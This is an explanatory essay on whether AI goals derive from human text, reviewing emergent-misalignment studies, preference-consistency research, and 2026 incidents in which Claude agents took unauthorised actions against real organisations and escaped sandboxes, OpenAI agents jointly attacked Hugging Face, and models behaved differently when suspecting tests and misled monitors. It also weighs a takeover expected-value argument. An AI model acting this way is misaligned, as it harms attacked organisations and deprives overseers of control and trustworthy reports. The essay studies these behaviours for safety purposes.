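Much of the disagreement is about how much of a future AI's motivation will come from imitating people and how much from reinforcement learning that rewards results. The human-data objection is stronger if imitation accounts for more of that motivation.

Researchers disagree about how much today's language models owe to pretraining and how much to later training. Byrnes thinks that their abilities come almost entirely from pretraining, and cites several papers that play down the role of reinforcement learning. One commenter objected that reinforcement learning is a growing part of how developers make these systems, so older papers may soon be out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise attributes recent gains increasingly to the later stages of training. Both sides could be right if the later stages mainly draw out abilities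 that the models gained in pretraining, but Marks and colleagues say that the extent to which this is true is very poorly understood. One group found that language models struggle to learn codes that are rare in their pretraining text, which suggests that the later stages add little. Another found that small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire the skill from scratch.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, is positive about current models. He thinks the choice between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a typical human would want is close, and he would probably choose Claude. He now puts the chance that pretraining alone leads to catastrophe at 1 to 5 per cent, down from 5 to 10 per cent at the start of 2024. In 2024 he put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 15 per cent from later training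 selecting a bad character, and at 20 to 25 per cent from reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, which remains his greatest worry.

A company might, for instance, train an AI to act as a chief executive and make money over many years. That training would reward it for acquiring resources, gaining influence and staying in operation. Hubinger expects that a small amount of such training only brings out a character the network had already learned to imitate, but that enough of it would create a new agent with long-term goals and a reason to scheme to protect them. He thought that in late 2025 developers were still mostly using small amounts, but were clearly moving towards more.

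A critic in the discussion of *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* replied that developers choose from the characters that human text makes likely, rather than from all mathematically possible agents. The critic argued that human writing contains a large and detailed concept of goodness, so escaping its influence would take "a LOT of selection", and doubted that reinforcement learning would ever apply that much, especially with other AIs watching for signs of trouble. Hubinger answered that developers will apply a great deal of selection, and that characters who refuse to seek power can't survive training that rewards only power-seeking.

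The honest adviser began nine times as likely as the flatterer, and each example that favoured flattery divided that ratio by four. After ten examples, the flatterer would be about 117,000 times as likely as the adviser. A strong tendency from pretraining can therefore disappear quickly if training consistently rewards something else, but it can last indefinitely if an honest adviser and a flatterer would score equally well. The amount of reinforcement learning matters less than whether it penalises the traits people want to keep.

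Reinforcement learning can produce capable agents without human examples. In 2017, networks that began with random connections reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go through self-play, so their skill could not have come from a human character. Marks and colleagues think that language model training tends to reuse characters the model already has, as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. They expect this to be less true if developers train AIs on tasks unlike anything in human life, such as reading industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories at once. Developers greatly expanded the later stages of training during 2025, but Marks and colleagues had not noticed their account becoming worse at predicting how assistants behave. They find it plausible that this will continue, but also that it won't.

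One motive that human text doesn't obviously explain is reward-seeking, a desire for high scores for their own sake. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* calls it the most notable candidate for an unintended goal and says models have already shown various signs of something like it. A model could have that motive and still talk like a helpful person, because talking that way earns high scores.

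### Cruelty is in the data too

Human values are not all benevolent. People have written enthusiastically about conquest, slavery and revenge, and a model learns to continue that writing too. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour in AIs to come from recognisable traits such as ambition, megalomania, paranoia and resentment. They see some advantage in this, since researchers know what to look for and have plenty of examples to study. But they warn that an assistant with a human-like view of itself might decide that people had mistreated it and sabotage its developer in revenge. They also consider the AIs in fiction poor role models, so they want to add stories about admirable AIs to the training data.

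*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* uses human imperfection to argue for going ahead with AI. It notes that Yudkowsky and Soares favour making humans more intelligent, and argues that if superintelligent humans would be acceptable, superintelligent AIs with similar morals should be too. This is a reasonable challenge to anyone who thinks an AI must have perfect values, but it is far from clear that a superintelligent human would be safe. Nobody has ever had that much power, and people with much less have often used it terribly. An enhanced human would also still have a human body and probably a family, unlike an AI with similar morals.

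Several commenters on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* doubted that people are reliably kind. One suspected that those who expect minds to be nice by default have lived among unusually nice people. Another mentioned factory farming, which most people pay for even though few of them wish animals harm. An AI that had learned its values from us might treat us the same way if we were as weak relative to it as farm animals are to us. It might do so even if it were fond of us, just as people drove many species they were fond of to extinction because they wanted the land for other uses.

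## 2025 and 2026: what experiments and incidents show about capability and goals in language models

Researchers can test parts of this dispute by changing what a language model learns, then measuring its conduct and abilities. If the possibility version of the thesis is true, conduct and abilities should be able to vary independently. The human-data objection could also be true, in which case the resulting conduct should still look recognisably human.

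### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model sometimes gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment", and *Nature* published a version of the study in January 2026. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rate of misaligned answers as 20 per cent on eight questions the researchers had selected and 6 per cent on 48 they had fixed in advance.

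When Betley's team presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the hostility disappeared, so the flaws alone can't explain the effect. A programmer who gives unsafe code to an unsuspecting customer is probably careless or malicious, while one who writes it for a class is not. This fits Marks and colleagues' idea that training examples act as evidence about which character is speaking.

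*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiment to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions and gave each a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The researchers trained separate copies of the model on each kind of answer, then asked the copies 44 unrelated questions. Both kinds of wrong answer produced broad misalignment, but correct answers didn't. When asked for ten ways to make money fast, a copy trained only on bad advice about car maintenance began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

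Wang and colleagues got a similar result from reinforcement learning. When they rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, it became broadly misaligned, even though a score carries much less information than a written example. In its reasoning before answering, the model sometimes took on a "bad boy" persona. They suggest that general badness is easy to specify because the network may already represent it.

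Bad training might simply make a model worse at everything, so that it gives harmful answers by mistake. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, checked for this. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 data sets and tested them with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misconduct, leaving out items on the subject of the training. They measured the change as

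shift = (rate of misconduct after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

For example, a model that deceives people 60 per cent of the time before training and 80 per cent afterwards has a shift of 0.5, because the rate rose by 20 points out of a possible 40. The average shift ranged from 0.001 for one model to 0.565 for another. Training on harmless answers to the same questions produced almost no shift.

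Six of the eight models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of their original scores on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. The other two lost about six points, and one of them had the largest shift in conduct, so lost ability may explain part of that shift. Six models also gave muddled answers 11 to 27 percentage points more often, and the researchers left those answers out of the misconduct rates. A model's size had no clear connection with how far its conduct shifted.

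These results support the possibility version of the thesis for models at this level of ability. Training on a few thousand examples could replace much of a model's good conduct with bad conduct while leaving most of its measured skill intact. But none of these experiments produced a model that single-mindedly pursued something like paperclips, and the misconduct was of kinds that people have written about for centuries.

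### Do values come in human-like bundles?

The effects of training a model to write unsafe code spread to crime and cruelty, which suggests that the model's values are not completely separate from one another and that the network groups traits much as human writing does. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they called a "toxic persona". It was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it in the misaligned copies suppressed their misconduct.

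Nadaf found a similar structure in a smaller model before any bad training. Blocking it during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while adding it to the untouched model raised them to as much as 45.4 per cent. However, blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad habit, so the structure may do more than represent a character. Nadaf also couldn't reproduce Betley's contrast in the model's answers. Copies trained on the security-course version gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 per cent for copies trained on plain insecure code.

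In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the source of such patterns and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. One possible reason is that the answers are written in the assistant's voice, so they train the model to play the villain rather than describe one.

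Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, they measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the training data in the original network's internal representation. After training, prompts closer to that data drew more evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil. Models merely told to play an evil character showed no such trend. Changing the format of the data but not its content weakened the effect by 52.5 per cent on average, and training on advice had a stronger effect than training on code.

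Fine-tuned models also seem to become misaligned in more than one way. Betley's eight questions give each model a single rate of misalignment, and Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates. In 68 per cent of the pairs, the two models' shifts differed by more than 0.20 for at least one kind of misconduct, most often deception. Different kinds of misconduct therefore do tend to occur together, but only loosely, and the groupings depend on details of the training that have little to do with morality.

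Their looseness makes it hard to say how easily developers can repair the damage. Wang and colleagues restored good behavior with about 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports an almost immediate recovery, but attributes most of it to differences in answer length. After the researchers equalized the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign models.

Bundling could help developers, since training a model in one good trait might bring others with it, but it also means that a fault in one part of training can spread. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes models that learned reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Their misalignment rose as they learned to cheat, while models that never learned to cheat showed no increase. When the training instructions treated cheating as acceptable, misalignment stayed about as low as in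 the models that never cheated. The researchers then tried to get the same protection from artificial documents that presented cheating as compatible with good character. The models adopted this belief and maintained it even in debate, but the documents did not prevent misalignment from spreading. A model can thus hold a belief about right and wrong that has little effect on its conduct, much as critics of the human-data objection have argued.

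### What the training text says about AI

Marks and colleagues wanted to add stories about admirable AIs to the training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch to test whether such text makes a difference. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more learned from ordinary text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. The documents showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other.

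The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 two-option dilemmas. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in some of the dilemmas but not others.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, situations in the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
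|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Much of the difference survived the later stages of training. When Tice and colleagues also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained with good examples still chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one pretrained on ordinary text. Adding the good examples only in the last 1 per cent of pretraining worked nearly as well as including them throughout. After the later training, the model pretrained with bad examples did better than the one pretrained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that undesirable behaviour may be easier to train away if the model learned it early.

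The good examples lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. Models with similar abilities can therefore make very different choices, which is consistent with the possibility version of the thesis. Human text also influences those choices, which supports the human-data objection. It is less clear that the models cared about the outcomes, because a model can pick the better of two written options by having learned what AIs in stories usually do. The models were also far less capable than the leading systems, and the researchers trained only one of each kind. The good examples did not protect against emergent misalignment.

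### Consistent preferences and inconsistent errors

An agent with contradictory preferences can't have a utility function, because no set of scores would match its choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether more capable models have more consistent preferences. They had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. A model that prefers the parrot to a holiday, the holiday to a bicycle and the bicycle to the parrot has circular preferences. Choosing at random would make a quarter of such triples circular, but in the largest models the rate was below 1 per cent.

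Since the same model may answer differently on different occasions, the researchers gave each outcome an average score and a spread:

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((average of x − average of y) ÷ √(spread of x² + spread of y²))

Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x scores 1 point higher on average and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time. The formula fitted larger models' choices better. Some of the preferences alarmed the researchers, including cases in which a model valued its own existence above human well-being.

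Such preferences may shift with the wording of the question. Mazeika and colleagues accept that framing can affect answers, so they asked each question with the options in both orders and pooled the results. If a model always picks the first option, its two answers cancel out and the method treats it as indifferent. This doesn't control for other changes in wording. A model might also choose differently in a conversation, or when it has to act, than when it is asked which state of the world it prefers and can answer only "A" or "B".

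Even if the preferences are stable, greater consistency doesn't favour any particular values. A perfect paperclip maximiser would never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a model to share the preferences of a citizens' assembly. This reduced its political bias, including in new situations, so at least some of these preferences could still be changed.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at consistency in a different way. They asked whether capable AIs fail by steadily pursuing the wrong thing or by acting erratically. They split a model's errors into two parts:

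error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance ÷ error

Suppose the right answer is 0 and a model answers 4, 5 and 6 on three attempts. It misses by 5 on average, so bias² is 25, while the variance is only about 0.67. Incoherence is under 3 per cent, and the model behaves as if it were aiming at 5. If it instead answers −5, 0 and 5, the average is correct, so all the error is variance and incoherence is 100 per cent.

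The researchers gave science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety to several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, usually collecting at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more incoherent its errors were. This held even for repeated attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer than usual reasoning were about as accurate as the others, but their errors were much less consistent.

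The effect of model size was mixed. In one family of models, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their ability to identify the lowest point improved faster than their ability to move towards it consistently.

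Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. This weakens the picture of a superintelligence as a flawless maximiser, but the finding has limits. Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model gets better at reaching its target. If bias² falls from 10 to 1 and variance from 10 to 5, incoherence rises from 50 to 83 per cent, although total error falls by more than two thirds. The tasks also had clear right answers, which the researchers believed the models had been trained to give. They warn that if developers train for the wrong thing, bias could come to dominate as models become more capable, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

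The two studies are compatible, because a model can be consistent when it picks between two outcomes in one word and erratic when it has to take hundreds of steps. But both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer systems can work on a single task for much longer.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, several AI agents entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents, each involving a different Claude model. An outside company had built the tests and told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records of its models' work and found no other cases as serious.

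The company at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning often described the internet as a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too much on the beliefs stated in that reasoning. It now attributes the incidents to two kinds of misalignment. One is recklessness, a willingness to do harm in narrow pursuit of a task. The other is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task.

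Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5. The company's researchers edited the evidence to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, then restarted the model from points in the original run. The model mentioned possible harm more often but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier work were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

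This fits poorly with the simple picture of a planner with a separate scoring rule, in which changing the goal never changes the predictions. Pursuing the task seems to have distorted the model's view of the facts, as critics who think goals and knowledge are mixed together might expect. This doesn't refute the possibility version of the thesis, because a different design could keep goals and knowledge separate.

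The other models behaved differently. An internal research model concluded that it was using a replica of the entire internet, then realised its mistake and stopped, though it usually carried on when researchers replayed that moment. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It was much less likely to proceed when there were signs that nobody had authorised the attack. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried several times to abandon its task.

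Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task, no attempt to hide evidence and no coordination with other agents in any of the four incidents. The harm was a means to finishing the exercise, so it resembles indifference more than hostility. But clear evidence that the target was real could make even Mythos 5 stop, so the indifference wasn't complete.

The mistaken internet connection doesn't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. The institute's testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions.

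In July 2026, OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored. This looks like reward-seeking, although students also try to find out how examiners will mark them.

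### How conduct changed between models

Anthropic compared its models using simulated tests based on the incidents. In one, the model could complete a security exercise only by going beyond the permitted limits. In another, it could finish an ordinary computing task only by probing or escaping its sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it.

| Claude model | Runs with severe harm, security exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
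|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5's misconduct was fairly consistent by Hägele and colleagues' measure. If a harmful run counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0, its 82 per cent rate of harmful runs gives a bias² of 0.67 and a variance of 0.15, so incoherence is 18 per cent. The same calculation gives an incoherence of 67 per cent for Mythos 5.1. These figures are rough because they pool different versions of the exercise and the automated tester was trying to provoke misconduct.

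The improvement in Mythos 5.1 came without a loss of skill. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it matches or exceeds Mythos 5 on the company's cybersecurity tests. The trend continued with Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security, a news site, reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5 had used files or credentials from outside its sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios in one test, compared with 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the newer model was better at finding software flaws and less likely to escape in controlled tests. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 substantially more capable on tasks with checkable results than Fable 5.1, which is Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model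 produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

Across these models, conduct didn't steadily improve or worsen as ability increased. Training appears to explain much of the difference. Anthropic couldn't find a single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour but suspects reward hacking in flawed training exercises played a large part. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of the eight released models in the table attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to cheat attacked in 38 per cent of runs. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning.

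This is encouraging for alignment methods at present levels of ability, since developers found a fault and made it much rarer while the models improved. It doesn't settle the dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares, who doubt that correcting a model's behavior also corrects the goal behind it. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed how badly Mythos 5 could behave. The company now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, because the incidents made it less certain. None of these models is a superintelligence, and none has had a realistic chance to take control from people.

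### When a model suspects a test

Whenever Mythos 5 did severe harm in a simulated run, its written reasoning treated some part of the situation as fake. In 76 per cent of those runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it treated the computer systems as real but the people as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did severe harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

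In these tests, the models were right that the situation wasn't real. Someone who robs a bank in a video game isn't a bank robber, so the results may make the models look worse than they are. Yudkowsky raised the more familiar worry that an AI will behave well because it knows people are watching.

The rate of harm measured in tests can be far above or below the rate in actual use. Suppose a model does harm in 40 per cent of the situations it classifies as fake and 2 per cent of those it classifies as real. If it correctly classifies 90 per cent of tests as fake and mistakes 5 per cent of real situations for fake ones, testers will measure a rate of about 36 per cent, while the rate in actual use will be about 4 per cent. If the 40 and 2 per cent are swapped, testers will measure about 6 per cent and the rate in actual use will be about 38 per cent.

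Testers can't rely on asking a model what it believes. Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers to questions about its conduct, and it was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its reply. Its stated beliefs could also mislead other AI systems. When Anthropic tested some new monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitors missed the incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

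More realistic tests would help, but models are getting better at noticing tests, or at least quicker to suspect them. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic thinks this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96 per cent of cases an early version of Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment test. That leaves testers very few cases in which to observe how the model behaves when it suspects nothing.

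## 2012 to 2026: could the goals be beyond human understanding, and would that rule out safety?

A superintelligence might have goals that make no sense to people at all. "Incomprehensible" can mean three things here, and writers don't always say which they mean.

### Strange, tangled and inexpressible goals

A goal can be strange but easy to state, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay. It is hard to see why anyone would care so much about this, but it would be easy to tell whether an AI was succeeding.

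A goal can also be too complex to state. An AI might have hundreds of drives that strengthen, weaken or cancel each other depending on the circumstances. Each drive might be familiar, but an adequate description of what the AI wanted overall would be too long to read.

Finally, a goal can be inexpressible because it depends on concepts that people lack. A dog can watch its owner fill in a tax return every year without learning what she is trying to do, because it has no concept of tax.

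The paperclip example illustrates only strange goals, not incomprehensible ones. Carlsmith notes that a true paperclip maximiser would have "human-like" motives in one sense, because it would use the ordinary human concept of a paperclip. The orthogonality thesis also covers tangled and inexpressible goals, as long as the agent can handle them, but the paperclip example gives no reason to expect them.

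Bostrom's warning requires only that an AI's goals be strange, because a simple goal that leaves people out is dangerous enough. Yudkowsky and Soares base theirs on tangled goals. Inexpressible ideas matter most to the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, who wrote *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 book on the ethics of AI. He is mainly concerned, though, with an AI's plans and people's instructions rather than with the AI's own goals. An AI that clearly wanted to be rid of people would also be worse than one with a baffling interest in the far side of the Moon, so how well people understand a goal is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

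### Bostrom's three ways to predict a goal

Bostrom thought that people might predict what a superintelligence would want even if much of its thinking was opaque to them, and he suggested three ways to do so.

One way to predict an AI's behaviour is to look at its design. If the designers can make the AI stably pursue a goal they have chosen, someone who knew who was going to build it, and what they wanted from it, could predict something about its behaviour before it existed.

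Another is inheritance. A precise digital copy of a human brain might keep that person's motives, perhaps even after engineers enhanced it into a superintelligence. Bostrom advised caution because copying or enhancement could easily corrupt those motives.

The last is instrumental convergence, which lets people predict some of an agent's intermediate goals without knowing its final goal. Bostrom thought these predictions would work better for more intelligent agents, since they are more likely to notice what would help them.

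Predicting an AI's goals from its design works much less well for trained neural networks. The developers' intentions are evidence of which behavior they rewarded, but poor evidence of what the AI will pursue in unfamiliar situations.

A model can inherit human motives from human writing instead of a copied brain, a route Bostrom didn't discuss. The writing records what people said but leaves out the biology that produced their motives. Bostrom's caution applies here too, since reinforcement learning after pretraining could corrupt whatever the model inherited.

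Predictions based on instrumental convergence hold up best, because they don't depend on how anyone made the agent. They would work even for a goal that can't be expressed. A deer can't understand why people want a motorway, but if it could reason at all, it could learn that people take land. However, this approach predicts only what an AI will use, and Gallow's results suggest that even this is uncertain when nobody knows anything about the final goal. To learn the final goal, people would need other evidence, such as the preferences shown by a model's choices or the activity inside its network.

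### A tangle of drives

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce complex, unintended drives, which would be rough substitutes for what the developers wanted. Yudkowsky used to write about near misses, such as an AI that cared about love, fun and novelty but not about music or freedom. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says current technology is too crude to come that close. He expects that an AI will get some things roughly right in training, but that what best satisfies its drives outside training will be very different from what the developers hoped for.

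How hard a tangle of drives is to describe depends on how the drives interact. Suppose an AI has 30 drives, each of which a situation either triggers or doesn't. That gives 2^30 combinations, or about a billion. If the drives' effects simply add up, 30 numbers are enough to describe every combination, but if each combination has its own effect, a full description needs about a billion entries. People are probably somewhere in between. Nobody could write out everything a close friend values, yet most of us can predict our friends fairly well. Carlsmith notes that human behaviour also comes from a tangle of mechanisms, so being tangled isn't enough to make a mind alien.

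Yudkowsky and Soares also use complexity to argue that an AI would never have enough matter and energy. If it has a huge mix of preferences, they write, "at least one is likely to be open-ended", and the AI could always use more resources to satisfy that one a little better. Suppose each preference has a 2 per cent chance of being open-ended, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is open-ended is then 18 per cent with 10 preferences and 87 per cent with 100.

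Carlsmith questions the first step, because an AI with alien motives might have only a few, or even just one, such as its own odd version of reward. The calculation also assumes that the preferences are independent, but a training method that discouraged open-ended preferences might discourage all of them together.

His more important objection is that a reason to seize power can be outweighed by reasons not to. Suppose an AI values what it would gain by taking over at 50 points, a failed attempt at −100 and the lying it would have to do at −30, while obeying is worth 0. If its chance of success is 80 per cent, then

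value of trying = (0.8 × 50) − (0.2 × 100) − 30 = −10

and it obeys, even though it would like more power. At a 99 per cent chance of success, trying is worth 18.5 points, so it tries. An open-ended preference is therefore most dangerous in an AI that could take over easily. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume an AI in that position, and that the assumption is wrong for the less powerful AIs that will come first.

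### Humans who serve ants

Conitzer assumes that an AI would follow people's instructions, and asks whether people could give a superintelligence sensible instructions at all. Nobody can give an example of an option that humans couldn't think of, so he imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests. The humans succeed if they do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts. He tells the story through seven short memoirs by humans who serve ants in different ways.

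In the second memoir, the humans get great satisfaction from killing anteaters, which sounds ideal for ants but still harms them. The humans have covered much of the land with anteater farms, and they drop each anteater next to an ant colony before spearing it. Sometimes the anteater eats many ants first. This saddens the humans, but the system gives them the most satisfaction on average.

As an invented example of how this could happen, suppose the humans gain 10 points for each anteater they kill and lose 0.01 points for each ant eaten. Without humans, five wild anteaters would eat 10,000 ants a year. If the humans only guard the colonies, they kill all five anteaters after each has eaten 300 ants, so 1,500 ants die and the humans score 35. If they instead farm and release 1,000 anteaters, and kill each one after it has eaten 50 ants, they score 9,500, but 50,000 ants die, five times as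 many as would have died without humans.

Ants can presumably grasp the goal of killing anteaters, at least as well as they grasp anything, but they can't understand the farm and would never know what had gone wrong. Conitzer contrasts this with the usual paperclip stories, in which people can see afterwards that they should have expected trouble.

People who couldn't understand a superintelligence's goals might still notice that more of them were dying. They could judge many of its actions by their results, as a patient who knows no chemistry can tell that a medicine is making her worse. But this protects them only if they can still stop the superintelligence after seeing the results, and Yudkowsky thinks they would not get that chance.

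The ants could prevent anteater farms by allowing only actions that ants recognise. In another memoir, the humans study a fungus and lead infected ants away from the colony, but they can't use an antifungal drug because it is too far beyond ants' understanding, so the colonies collapse. Conitzer adds that even recognisable actions might not be safe, because humans could lead ants towards anteaters to get the satisfaction of saving them. If the humans may only give information, they can tell the ants where food is but can't explain infection. These restrictions make the humans less useful as well as less dangerous.

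In the last memoir, humans instead try to work out what ants would want if they understood everything that humans do. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided that ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could see other colonies develop faster. At 99.5 per cent of the speed of light, one year on the ship would be about ten years for the colonies. Ants really could not express this goal. Conitzer doubts that there is a fact about whether they would want it, because ants that could understand the question would be very different from actual ants. The Council might decide to give ants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, but that would reflect the Council's own view of what is good for them.

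People may be in a better position than ants, because they have language and can learn from explanations. Conitzer considers this but isn't confident that human brains can learn everything important. He mentions that a century after physicists developed quantum theory, people have made little progress towards an intuitive understanding of it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because physicists can state the theory exactly and use it to design lasers. People might likewise be able to write down a superintelligence's goal without being able to picture it.

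Conitzer suspects that many alignment researchers have a less extreme AI in mind, perhaps one far better than people at some things but not everything. He thinks their methods may be valuable for such systems. He thinks the extreme case would require answers to some of the hardest problems in philosophy, including whether there are moral facts, but he doesn't call it hopeless.

### Refusing harmful options

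In his November 2025 essay, Carlsmith starts from an intermediate case and asks whether AIs with alien motives could still be safe. He was about to start a job at Anthropic when he published it, but was speaking only for himself.

Carlsmith's answer depends on what people want the AI to do. Yudkowsky uses the word "sovereign" for an AI that people could trust to shape the whole future without ever accepting correction. Carlsmith accepts that a sovereign would need almost exactly the right values, and that current methods can't provide them. But he doesn't think people should try to build one, because even a sovereign with perfect values would take control from them. He would rather have an AI that follows instructions and rejects any chance to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this is the better aim for now, but they expect it to fail too.

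An AI like this would apply rules to its actions, not just compare their results. Someone with a strict rule against lying won't tell a lie today even to avoid telling five next week. Similarly, Carlsmith wants an AI to follow an instruction now even if doing so gets it switched off and unable to follow later ones. He still expects people to want AIs that can pursue long-term results, such as making money over ten years. The AI would pursue them because someone had told it to, and only in ways its other instructions allowed.

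Yudkowsky has argued that powerful AIs won't behave like this, because an agent that doesn't consistently maximise one utility function can lose out, for example by paying for a series of exchanges that leave it with what it had at the start. Carlsmith doubts that such losses would usually be large enough to matter. He points out that charisma and energy seem to do much more for people's success than perfectly consistent preferences.

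He compares the problem to recognising cats. Neural networks that classify pictures don't do it the way people do, and researchers can make "adversarial examples", altered pictures that a network mislabels but a person wouldn't. Yet the networks work well enough on most new photographs to be useful. An AI that could sort actions into harmful and harmless equally well might be safe, even if it did so in a way no human would.

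Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty in every training case but differs from it in some others. This AI would be dangerous only if the two concepts differed in a situation where it had a real opportunity to do serious harm. People's concepts of honesty also differ a little, and they still manage to trust one another.

Carlsmith thinks small errors matter less for a rule than for a goal. To recognise a cat in a new photograph, a network needs only a fairly accurate concept of what cats look like. If it had to produce the most catlike picture possible, it might exploit every flaw in that concept. A rule against seizing power works more like recognition, because the AI only has to reject the bad options, not find the action furthest from seizing power. He says he has seen arguments that slightly wrong long-term goals lead to worthless futures,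 but no similar argument that slightly wrong rules lead to catastrophe.

Carlsmith's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that alien motives guarantee disaster, because it shows that an AI can behave safely without sharing human values. It leaves open whether developers can build such an AI, and Carlsmith concedes several weaknesses.

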